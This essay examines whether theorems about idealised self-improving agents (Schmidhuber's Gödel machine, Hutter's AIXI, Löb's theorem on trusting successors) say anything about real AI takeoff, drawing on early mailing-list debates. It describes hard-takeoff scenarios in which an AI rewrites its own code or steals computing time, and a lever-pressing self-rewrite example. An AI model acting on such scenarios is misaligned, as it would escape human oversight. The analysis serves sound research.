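# Whether formal results about idealised self-improving agents bear on real AI takeoff

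## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next one. Since the early 2000s, researchers have proved theorems about idealised programs that do this. Some people cite these theorems, and older ones, to argue that a self-improving machine would quickly become far more capable than humans, while others cite them to argue that no machine could. Sceptics of both arguments reply that nobody will ever build the machines the theorems describe.

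In June 2008, Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his data-compression software, asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. His message, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that evolution had produced brains able to learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge from only about 10⁷ bits of genetic information, so people ought to be able to understand their own code. Against, he claimed that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. (Algorithmic or Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.) Most of the dispute is about whether a claim like this, about an abstract device and an exactly defined quantity, can support a conclusion about real computers over the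 next few decades.

### The early participants

Much of the early argument took place by email. The philosopher David Chalmers remarked in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) that academics had mostly ignored the idea of machines improving themselves past human level, and that the discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. One early forum was the Extropians list, started in 1991. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in his timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) that many ideas Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed in public first came up there.

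Yudkowsky had co-founded that institute in 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its stated aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". He also ran the SL4 list, named after "Shock Level 4" on his scale for ranking futuristic ideas. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was supposed to measure what a person could take in stride, though people soon used it for whatever fascinated them. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics.

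Goertzel wanted to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he ran the AGI list, where others with the same aim gathered. In *Radical Futurism for Newbies*, he argued that a concerted effort could bring about a Singularity in less than a decade. "Singularity" is a popular but loose term for runaway machine intelligence.

Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter worked in another style, publishing definitions and theorems about optimal problem-solvers at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It gave people on the mailing lists something definite to argue about. The circles overlapped, with Schmidhuber and Chalmers both speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

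### Takeoff and Good's argument

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it hard or fast if it lasts days to months, and soft or slow if it lasts years or decades. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sketches a hard takeoff in which the first machine to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on far more computers. It can do either without waiting for a new chip factory.

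Writers differ in how broadly they define recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), requires a system that gets better at getting better. A program that buys more memory does not qualify, but one that engineers a faster type of memory might. His example of a loop that dies out is an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be no further gain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of growth under such feedback, uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the improvement dies out. By this broader definition, recursive self-improvement has already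 begun, since AI helps to write the code of new AI systems. Yampolskiy knew of no working example in 2015 that met his narrower definition.

The argument that such a process would run away comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. lukeprog traces a first version to 1959, and in it Good already said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The standard version is in Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far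 behind. Good wrongly expected such a machine by 2000, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that one can see which part carries the weight. Let G measure some capacity, for instance skill at designing AI systems. Call the human designers AI₀ and the first system to exceed them AI₁, and let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Now suppose that whenever G rises from one system to another, the G of the best system each can build rises at least in proportion. Then every generation can multiply G by at least δ, and after n generations

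G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀).

With δ = 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. Chalmers calls the supposition the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. The mathematical induction that follows is routine, but the thesis could easily be false. In a case Chalmers raises, a 10% increase yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement never stops, but the gains total only about 21%. Which case holds depends on how quickly AI design gets harder, which is an empirical question that logic alone can't settle.

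Good's argument also includes no timescale. To conclude that the explosion will happen "soon", Chalmers has to add the premise that machines beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. Even then, he takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he notes that some people would say days. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could therefore be a soft takeoff.

### Idealised agents

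Chalmers' argument doesn't specify what sort of machine AI₁ is. Most of the theorems are about idealised agents, which are much more specific: each is defined mathematically and has some feature that no real system has. Hutter's AIXI is a well-known example. Before each action it weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, a calculation that no computer could finish.

The most common of these assumptions is unlimited computing time. Yampolskiy describes a brute-force self-improvement method that checks every string of source code up to some length and selects one that provably does better. If a better program exists, the method will find it. But no real computer could check them all, because there are about 10³⁰¹ strings of just 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text.

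Many idealised agents also start with complete axioms, which are true statements about their hardware and surroundings. From these they can deduce what a rewrite would do without trying it. They have a fixed formal goal, a formula that scores every outcome, so "better" has an exact meaning. Real-world general-purpose software has no such formula. Yampolskiy points out that a change may help in one domain and hurt in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement.

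Some results exclude outside data. Mahoney's 2008 challenge, for example, did not count agents that received external information on how to improve or agents selected by an external test. Real AI developers rely on both. Finally, the idealised agent is usually one self-contained program that edits its own code, whereas an AI company also depends on chips, staff and electricity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists feedback loops that run through chip design, chip manufacture and the training of the next model, and one cycle of many of these loops could take months or years.

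A theorem about an idealised agent can still apply to real machines, depending on what the idealisation changes and what the theorem shows. Suppose someone proves that an agent cannot do a certain thing even with unlimited computing time. A real machine has less time, so it cannot do the thing either, provided the other assumptions carry over. But a proof that the agent can do something with unlimited time does not show that a real machine can. If the idealisation instead takes away something real machines have, proofs of what the agent can do may carry over, while proofs of what it cannot do may not. For example, a proof that a sealed-off program cannot improve itself does not rule out self-improvement by a program with access to the internet and a laboratory.

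### Programs, proofs and consistency

A program is a finite list of instructions. Because the list is text, a program can take another program's text, or even its own, as input. For example, a word-counting program can count the words in its own source file. This kind of self-reference makes it possible to define self-improvement, and most of the impossibility theorems also depend on it.

Turing gave the idea of a program its standard mathematical form in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and when to stop. For example, a machine can add 1 to a number written in tally marks by moving right along the marks to the first blank square, writing a mark there and stopping. A suitable Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given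 enough time, so what mathematicians prove about all Turing machines also holds for ordinary software.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it would stop, because that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers correctly in every case. If a program H did, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". When run on its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not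 stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Particular cases can still be settled, since a program whose only instruction is to print "hello", for instance, will stop.

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements, all precise enough for a computer to check. In one formal theory of arithmetic, S(x) means the number after x, and two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, 1 is written S(0) and 2 is written S(S(0)), so a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 must derive S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). The second axiom gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), and the first gives S(0) + 0 = S(0), so the right-hand side becomes S(S(0)).

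A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Ordinary arithmetic has an axiom that 0 does not come after any number, so adding the axiom S(0) = 0, which makes 0 come after itself, would make the theory inconsistent. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If a program rewrites itself whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite is good, and the theory it uses is inconsistent, it would therefore accept any rewrite. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a closely related result, is the reason proof-based agents have difficulty trusting successors that reason as they do.

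### What a theorem could settle

People who say that a theorem "bears on takeoff" may have any of four questions in mind.

1. Is self-improvement possible at all?
2. If it is, does it have a ceiling, and how high?
3. How fast does it go?
4. When can an agent trust its successor, the new version of itself or the new system that it would put in its own place?

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible, how fast it would be, and whether an agent can trust its successor are separate questions. Yudkowsky distinguishes arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible, such as appeals to Gödel's theorem, from the problem he considers open, which is how large the returns are when a system reinvests its improvements in further improvement. He illustrates that problem with the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in that reactor led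 on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A factor above 1 means that the reaction grows, but its speed also depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. In this example, the difference in generation time changes the speed by a factor of about a thousand. An agent might also improve quickly without any guarantee that its successor will keep its goals.

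Even a theorem that addresses the right question is rarely a forecast, which has to state what will probably happen to actual systems and by when. Many theorems in computer science describe the worst case. The halting theorem, for example, shows that any proposed test of whether programs halt will fail on some program, but that program need not be one that anyone wants to run. Other theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as a problem grows without limit. Suppose one method needs n² steps for a problem of size n and another needs 1,000,000 × n. The second is faster for very large problems, but the first is faster for every problem smaller than a million. Yampolskiy makes the same point about the usual notation for how much computation a method needs, which leaves out constant factors that can change which method is faster in practice.

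One of the positions Yudkowsky sets out is the "intelligence fizzle". It starts from the observation that, for most interesting tasks known to computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. It concludes that millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get only logarithmically more done than one. This conclusion depends on the assumption that designing better AI is like those tasks, at the sizes that matter and for the methods researchers really use. The assumption is easy to overlook when the conclusion sounds like common sense. It might be right, but it needs evidence from AI research.

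## The Gödel machine and the dispute over its practical value

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how the Gödel machine finds its rewrites and proves them useful. It gives two main theorems, one on how good a rewrite must be before the machine will make it and one on how long the machine takes to find a proof. The second matters more for takeoff because it gives the time needed to reach the first rewrite.

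### The design, step by step

The machine runs two programs side by side. A solver deals with the outside world, for instance by steering a robot, and it can be any existing method, however poor. A proof searcher looks for useful changes to the machine's software, including the proof searcher's own code. The machine has a single life of T time steps, and its programmers give it a utility function, a formula that scores its prospects. The typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

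u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)].

Here s is the entire content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. E is the average over everything the environment might do, given s and Env. The formula accounts for the reward the solver could have earned in the time it spends searching for proofs.

To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which its programmers have to supply.

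- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might be that the counter pointing to the next instruction goes up by 1 at every step unless the program jumps.
- Environment axioms limit how the world can respond to the machine's actions. They can be as weak as "the world follows some computable probability distribution" or as strong as a complete prediction of every input.
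- Utility axioms define u, and related axioms define the rewards and costs that go into it. For example, an axiom might add 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- Initial-state axioms list the software that the machine starts with, bit by bit. This isn't circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

The proof searcher combines these with the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. It tests proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. A technique can read the machine's memory, including the searcher's code, and it builds a proof with six special instructions. One of them adds an axiom, for example, and another applies a rule of logic to two earlier lines. Techniques have no other way to change the proof, so every line follows from the axioms its programmers supplied or from something the machine has observed,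 such as that bits 6 to 9 of its memory read 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine can therefore use its observations of the world in its proofs.

A technique can also propose a rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The searcher then looks for a proof of a "target theorem" about that program:

u(run switchprog at time t₁) > u(leave the software alone at t₁ and keep searching).

When a technique proves such a statement, a checking routine confirms that t₁ has not passed, waits until then and hands control to switchprog. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. Switchprog can replace the solver, the proof searcher and the axioms. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement under the old one. It cannot change a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

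The proof does not have to cover every detail. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a Gödel machine controls an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, even if it has not worked out the best route.

### Why no later rewrite is worth waiting for

A procedure that takes the first improvement it finds can get stuck, just as a walker who only goes uphill ends up on a hilltop that may be far below the highest one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out for the Gödel machine in a particular sense. If the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine runs a switchprog, running it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

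The proof takes only a few lines. The machine compares switching now with continuing to search. The utility of continuing already includes every good rewrite the machine would later find and make. If any of those were worth waiting for, continuing would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and its solver earns 1 point an hour. Its proof searcher comes across rewrite A, which would earn 2 points an hour but delete the searcher. If the searcher kept running, it would find rewrite B after another 100 hours, and B earns 10 points an hour. Switching to A now yields 2,000 points, while continuing yields 100 + 9,000 = 9,100, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem for A if its axioms are true. Now suppose A leaves the searcher running at full speed. The machine can adopt A, still find B after 100 hours and collect 200 + 9,000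 = 9,200 points, so A passes. The machine can prove this without identifying B, by showing that A doesn't slow the search and earns more in the meantime.

A rewrite is therefore "globally optimal" only relative to the other rewrites that the machine's own searcher would go on to find. If the searcher is weak, a mediocre rewrite can meet this definition because the searcher would not have found a better one.

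Schmidhuber's condition that the axioms are consistent is also slightly too weak for the argument, which needs them to be true of the machine and its world. An axiom that memory bits never flip by accident is consistent but false of real chips, and a machine that relied on it might prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would work with statements that hold only with a certain probability.

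Readers often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from ruining the machine. He answered, and repeats in Serious Science's lecture *Gödel Machine*, that the first proof already takes later rewrites into account because the utility function runs to the end of the machine's life. This is correct if the machine can find such a proof. An objection from October 2004, based on Löb's theorem, is that the machine may be unable to find one when its successor will rely on proofs of its own.

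### The cost of finding a proof

The default proof searcher in Schmidhuber's design adapts universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin invented in the 1970s. It gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. For example, if the programming language has 64 instructions, a ten-instruction technique has probability 1/64¹⁰, or 1/2⁶⁰, so it is 60 bits long.

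The search goes through phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, the searcher takes each technique whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ, runs it for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, erases its work and moves on to the next. A technique that needs f steps to produce its proof gets enough time once 2ⁱ reaches f/P(w). Since all the probabilities add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most about 2ⁱ steps in total. Finding the proof therefore takes roughly

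f/P(w) = f × 2ⁿ steps

for a technique of n bits.

If a technique is 60 bits long and runs for a million steps, the search needs about 10⁶ × 2⁶⁰, or 10²⁴, steps to find its proof. This takes about two weeks at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers if one step is one arithmetic operation. Adding 40 bits to the technique, the length of five characters of text, raises the search to about 10³⁶ steps, or 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle techniques only ten bits longer in the same time.

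Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor. If some technique can prove a theorem of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the search needs at most a constant times f(k). The constant is essentially 1/P(w), which doesn't change as k grows. For the 100-bit technique, it is about 10³⁰. Because asymptotic notation ignores constants, the method counts as optimal even when nobody could finish running it.

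There are ways to speed up the search. A short technique can generate a long proof, so the search time depends on the length of the technique rather than the length of the proof. If a 60-bit technique can print a 10,000-bit proof, universal search may find the proof in weeks, whereas a search through all proofs in order of length might have to go through about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Builders can also start with a better searcher, since the global optimality theorem holds for any searcher. Schmidhuber suggests borrowing from existing theorem-proving software and adding useful theorems about the searcher to the axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to derive them.

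He also describes a searcher that learns from its successes. After finding a proof, it keeps the technique and spends half of its later search time on techniques that begin with the old one. Suppose the next proof needs the old 60-bit technique plus 10 new bits. The search then takes about 2,000 times as long as running the technique itself, instead of about 10²¹ times as long for a new 70-bit technique. One rewrite could therefore make the next one come sooner, but only if later proofs resemble earlier ones, and the first proof still requires the full search.

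Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof technique for a rewrite that would matter, such as a much better learning algorithm, so the search-time formula can't predict when the machine would make one. The global optimality theorem can't predict this either. It shows only that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal, which would hold even if the machine searched for its whole lifetime and never changed its code.

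### Machines that never rewrite themselves

Some Gödel machines would never change. Even with unlimited computing time, a machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, perhaps because its axioms are too weak. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which no target theorem is provable. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) refers to Rice's theorem, which on an extreme reading means that a machine can only ever prove trivial improvements.

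Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a good answer to the claim that useful proofs never exist, but it does not show that they exist for the improvements people care about, and a machine that accepts only proven rewrites can miss real improvements. Schmidhuber also argues that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But AI researchers rarely prove that a new training method is better. They try it and measure the results, and the field has advanced a long way this way.

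A rewrite can also be provably useful without making the machine any smarter. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. If the machine starts with a sophisticated solver that needs a long set-up phase, it may quickly prove that it should abandon the set-up and press the lever. It might even delete its proof searcher. In another example, a machine with a hundred-year lifetime proves that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. Both changes are globally optimal, but only the second looks like the start of an intelligence explosion, and the difference comes from the environment and the goal.

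In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber says that Gödel machines "in a certain sense" formalise Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion. They do formalise the idea of a machine that redesigns itself. But in Chalmers' version of the argument, the explosion depends on the proportionality thesis (that each gain in ability makes a proportional further gain possible), and neither of Schmidhuber's theorems implies this.

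### AIXI and its time-bounded version

Hutter's AIXI is optimal in a similar sense, but it never rewrites itself. It combines a set of hypotheses ν₁, ν₂, … about its environment into a single weighted prediction:

ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + …,

where the weights add up to at most 1. In the full version the hypotheses include every computable probability distribution. In each cycle, AIXI works out which sequence of actions has the highest expected reward according to ξ, up to some horizon. It takes the first action in that sequence, observes what happens and calculates again.

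Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, provided that at least one agent can achieve this in every environment under consideration. This condition excludes traps, such as a single choice, without clues, between a door that leads to lifelong reward and one that leads to nothing. No learning method can do well both when the first door is the right one and when the second is. Hutter also showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one.

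AIXI generally needs unlimited computing power for every action, so Hutter designed a time-bounded version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Before acting, it goes through every proof up to some length L and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest self-rating. According to Schmidhuber's comparison, the preparation takes time proportional to L × 2ᴸ, and each cycle takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ. For programs of up to 100 bits that run for a million steps, one action could take about 10³⁶ steps, which would take 40 billion years, as in the proof-search example.

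Schmidhuber's main criticism of Hutter's designs is that their proof searchers are fixed, so their enormous slowdown is permanent. A Gödel machine has an advantage in principle, because it might prove that a faster searcher is worthwhile and switch to it. But it has to find that proof with its initial searcher, so it starts with the same kind of slowdown.

AIXI also shows that optimality and self-improvement are separate properties. It would get better at its tasks by learning about its surroundings, but its code would stay as Hutter wrote it.

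### What Schmidhuber concluded about takeoff

Schmidhuber himself drew a strong conclusion from this work. In an email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he was asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours or days. He answered "High for the next few decades". His main reason was that some of his group's own work seemed to be almost there. On recursive self-improvement, he wrote that the "provably optimal way of doing this was published in 2003".

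Schmidhuber's supporting argument uses Hutter's HSEARCH, another fixed method, which can serve as the Gödel machine's first solver. For any well-defined problem, HSEARCH is nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from a constant amount of extra time. He reasons that almost all imaginable problems are so big that this extra time is negligible. He admits that many real-world problems are small enough for it to matter, and gives this as the only reason not to quit computer science research right away.

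That exception for "small" problems covers every problem that any computer has ever solved. In the 2003 report, Schmidhuber had put the constant slowdowns in methods like HSEARCH at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A computer running at 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. "Almost all" is mathematically correct because there are infinitely many bigger problems, but nobody will ever need to solve one of them.

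Readers of the interview made similar objections. One pointed out that a constant can be impractically large, and that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte involves numbers with exponents in the millions. Another replied that Schmidhuber knew this and liked to present his research "in its sexiest light". A third suspected that people who build general AI give high odds of success in the next few decades because they expect their own approach either to succeed by then or to fail.

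The theorems don't support Schmidhuber's forecast, because they don't give the time to the first important rewrite or the time between rewrites, and a forecast of hours or days would need both. The forecast might still turn out to be right for other reasons.

### The argument on the mailing lists

The AGI list had discussed the practical value of such results in November 2002, before the Gödel machine existed. Goertzel wrote that nobody could solve the general problem of intelligence without infinite computing resources, and he thought Hutter's work confirmed this. In extracts from the exchange that Hutter keeps on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, Goertzel calls the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", because the constant in the theorem for AIXI(t,l) hides the computation needed to try every other possible program before finding the best one.

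Goertzel did think the mathematics had shown that, if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, building a general AI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that general intelligence requires physical processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Goertzel strongly doubted this, but he pointed out that Hutter's results could not rule out the related possibility that an ordinary computer could be intelligent in principle while only exotic hardware would be fast enough in practice.

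James Rogers, another AGI designer on the list, liked Hutter's and Schmidhuber's work but thought it rested on unstated, subtly misleading assumptions, which he said he was not at liberty to explain. In an unsigned reply in Hutter's extracts, a writer who is probably also Rogers says the tractability problem "isn't as bad as it seems". The writer accepts that the resources required grow exponentially, but estimates that the exponent is small enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon chips.

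This kind of argument is reasonable, but its conclusion depends on the exponent, and the writer gave neither a value for it nor a way to measure it. If the number of steps for a task of size n is 2ⁿ, a task of size 100 takes about 10³⁰ steps, but if the number is 2 to the power n/5, the same task takes only about a million.

The dispute resumed on SL4 in November 2004. A correspondent named Christian wrote that he had criticised the Gödel machine on the list and didn't want to suggest it was practical, but still thought its direction was right. Goertzel (2004) disagreed in *RE: Calculemus*. He found Hutter and Schmidhuber's work beautiful as theory but expected it never to lead to anything practical, because "huge-resources AI and pragmatic-resources AI are very significantly different problems".

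Christian cited the PCP theorem from computer science to show that theory and practice could meet. The theorem shows that any mathematical proof can be rewritten so that a reader who checks a fixed number of randomly chosen bits will detect an error with high probability, however long the proof is. Goertzel asked how large the fixed number was and how long the rewriting took. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem makes proofs easier to check, but checking already takes little computation in a Gödel machine. Nearly all the computation goes into finding the proof.

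Goertzel's best evidence came from his own AI project, Novamente, which used an optimisation method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. He wanted to know how long the method, with a population of a given size, would take to get close to the best answer on a practical task such as recognising objects in pictures. The mathematics he knew could describe what happened to related methods as the population grew towards infinity, but he could not use it to answer his question. The same kinds of gaps separate the Gödel machine's theorems from a forecast.

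Christian and Goertzel were closer than their opening positions suggest. Christian wanted a system in which formal reasoning and optimisation help each other. The reasoner would examine how well methods perform in practice, run experiments and rewrite itself. Goertzel replied that this was very close to what he was doing with Novamente. Schmidhuber had tried something related in the 1990s with his success-story algorithm, which let a learning program modify itself and then undid the changes that had not led to faster reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 likewise uses tests instead of proofs.

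Despite his objection, Goertzel expected a Singularity soon, but from other methods. The amount of computation proof search needs is a good reason to doubt that a Gödel machine will cause a fast takeoff, but it isn't evidence about how quickly other kinds of systems could improve themselves.

Yudkowsky took a position between the two in 2008. He had argued that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would create a new kind of feedback loop, unlike evolution or human technology. A reader asked whether the Gödel machine blurred the boundary between thinking and thinking about thinking. Yudkowsky replied that it was a genuine example of the recursion he meant, but that the problem was "somewhat more difficult than Schmidhuber seems to think it is, to put it mildly". He added that some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might hamper the system with a protected level, a part it could not change.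 He didn't identify those suggestions or give an argument for his view, and said that a fuller explanation would belong in a series of posts on AIXI that he probably wouldn't write.

### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group tried to build a Gödel machine. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had fully implemented one before, and they identified several gaps in the original design. The utility function added up rewards over clock time, which was awkward to program. The target theorem did not spell out how the decision to switch was connected to the program that would then run. The design also left unclear how the memory should store the machine's model of its environment.

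They solved these problems with continuations, a tool from programming-language theory. A continuation describes what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B is true and D otherwise". The new target theorem compares two continuations. In one, the machine waits until time t and runs switchprog, and in the other it continues its normal schedule of solving and searching. The machine can look for a proof by proposing a rewrite and trying to prove it is better, or by generating theorems until one has the right form.

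The revised design also explicitly requires the machine to judge a rewritten version of itself by its current utility function. If it used the rewritten version's function instead, it could "improve" by giving itself a function that gives everything the maximum score.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. The searcher might use half the processing time until the first rewrite, but a computer twice as fast would make up for that. They warned that a badly chosen utility function could still lead the machine to rewrite itself into a poor program.

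Two years later Bas Steunebrink, by then a postdoctoral researcher in the group, described the state of the project to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself and other running programs. It divides a program's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer can examine itself up to about 50 million times a second. A program in Sleight can cripple itself but cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it.

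The project had produced a program that could change any part of itself, and Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. The harder part was getting the program to prove that a change was worthwhile, which it could not yet do. Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of how the system runs, which the machine would need for proofs about its own behaviour, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would cope, because they usually assume that what they reason about doesn't change, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the prover. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a run in which the machine proved a target theorem and rewrote itself.

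Steunebrink himself doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, run it and "just wait for it to launch us all into the singularity". He thought people would probably have to raise AI systems somewhat as they raise children, spending a lot of time with them, testing them now and then and correcting their mistakes. He was also working on AERA, a system designed to grow from a small starting program, and said he was hedging his bets by pursuing both approaches.

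## Löb's theorem and whether an agent can trust its successor

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof checker. In October 2004, Yudkowsky asked readers of SL4 and the AGI list how the machine could justify replacing that checker, since its successor would act on whatever the new one accepted. Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* that the machine must first prove that if the new checker accepts a statement P, then P is true. If the new checker uses the same axioms as the old one, Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this proof.

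### The October 2004 thread

The first replies tried to weaken this requirement. Goertzel suggested that the machine only had to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is either true or something the old checker would also have accepted. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work on cryptography, pointed out that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine would only have to show that the old and new provers prove the same theorems. It can do this without showing that the theorems are true.

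Yudkowsky replied that this would change Schmidhuber's design, in which a rewrite has to raise expected utility, because doing the same thing faster doesn't always raise it. He imagined a Gödel machine whose solver keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of an electric shock. A rewrite that doubles the solver's speed also doubles the shocks. To prove that a faster solver is better, the machine has to assume that its current solver works well. Likewise, to prove that a faster proof checker is better, it has to assume that its current proof checker works well. But if the machine's axioms include that assumption, the original problem returns.

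Yudkowsky sketched a repair that would split the Gödel machine into two parts and test changes to each differently. A rewrite of the solver would still have to raise expected utility, while a new proof checker would only have to reject every proof that the old one would reject. Some parts, such as the connection between the checker and everything else, could then never change, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying. He had not formalised the idea and warned that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. He had used the Gödel machine only to illustrate what he called a "very deep AI challenge" and didn't want to patch it. He was more interested in an AI that could compare different foundations for mathematics and choose between them.

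Dai thought the repair was unnecessary because builders could choose the initial axioms so that the only way to prove that a new proof checker raises expected utility is to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same answer as a full calculation, as alpha-beta search does in chess programs by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. But he knew of no formal system for proving that a shortcut will probably be useful even though it sometimes fails. Dai accepted that his system would miss any improvement its axioms couldn't prove and could not fix mistakes in those axioms.

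The dispute over Dai's proposal resumed after Yudkowsky spoke about the problem at the 2011 Singularity Summit, this time in the comments on *AI reflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One reader thought Dai's solution was correct. Another replied that it would let the machine copy its prover but not its rule for making decisions. The machine could show that the copy proves the same theorems, but it would have to assume that those theorems are true to show that acting on them is a good idea. A further comment noted that the Gödel machine avoids some of the difficulty because it compares each rewrite with remaining unchanged. Oddly, this means the machine might agree to turn itself into a certain agent but refuse to hand over to the same agent in any other way.

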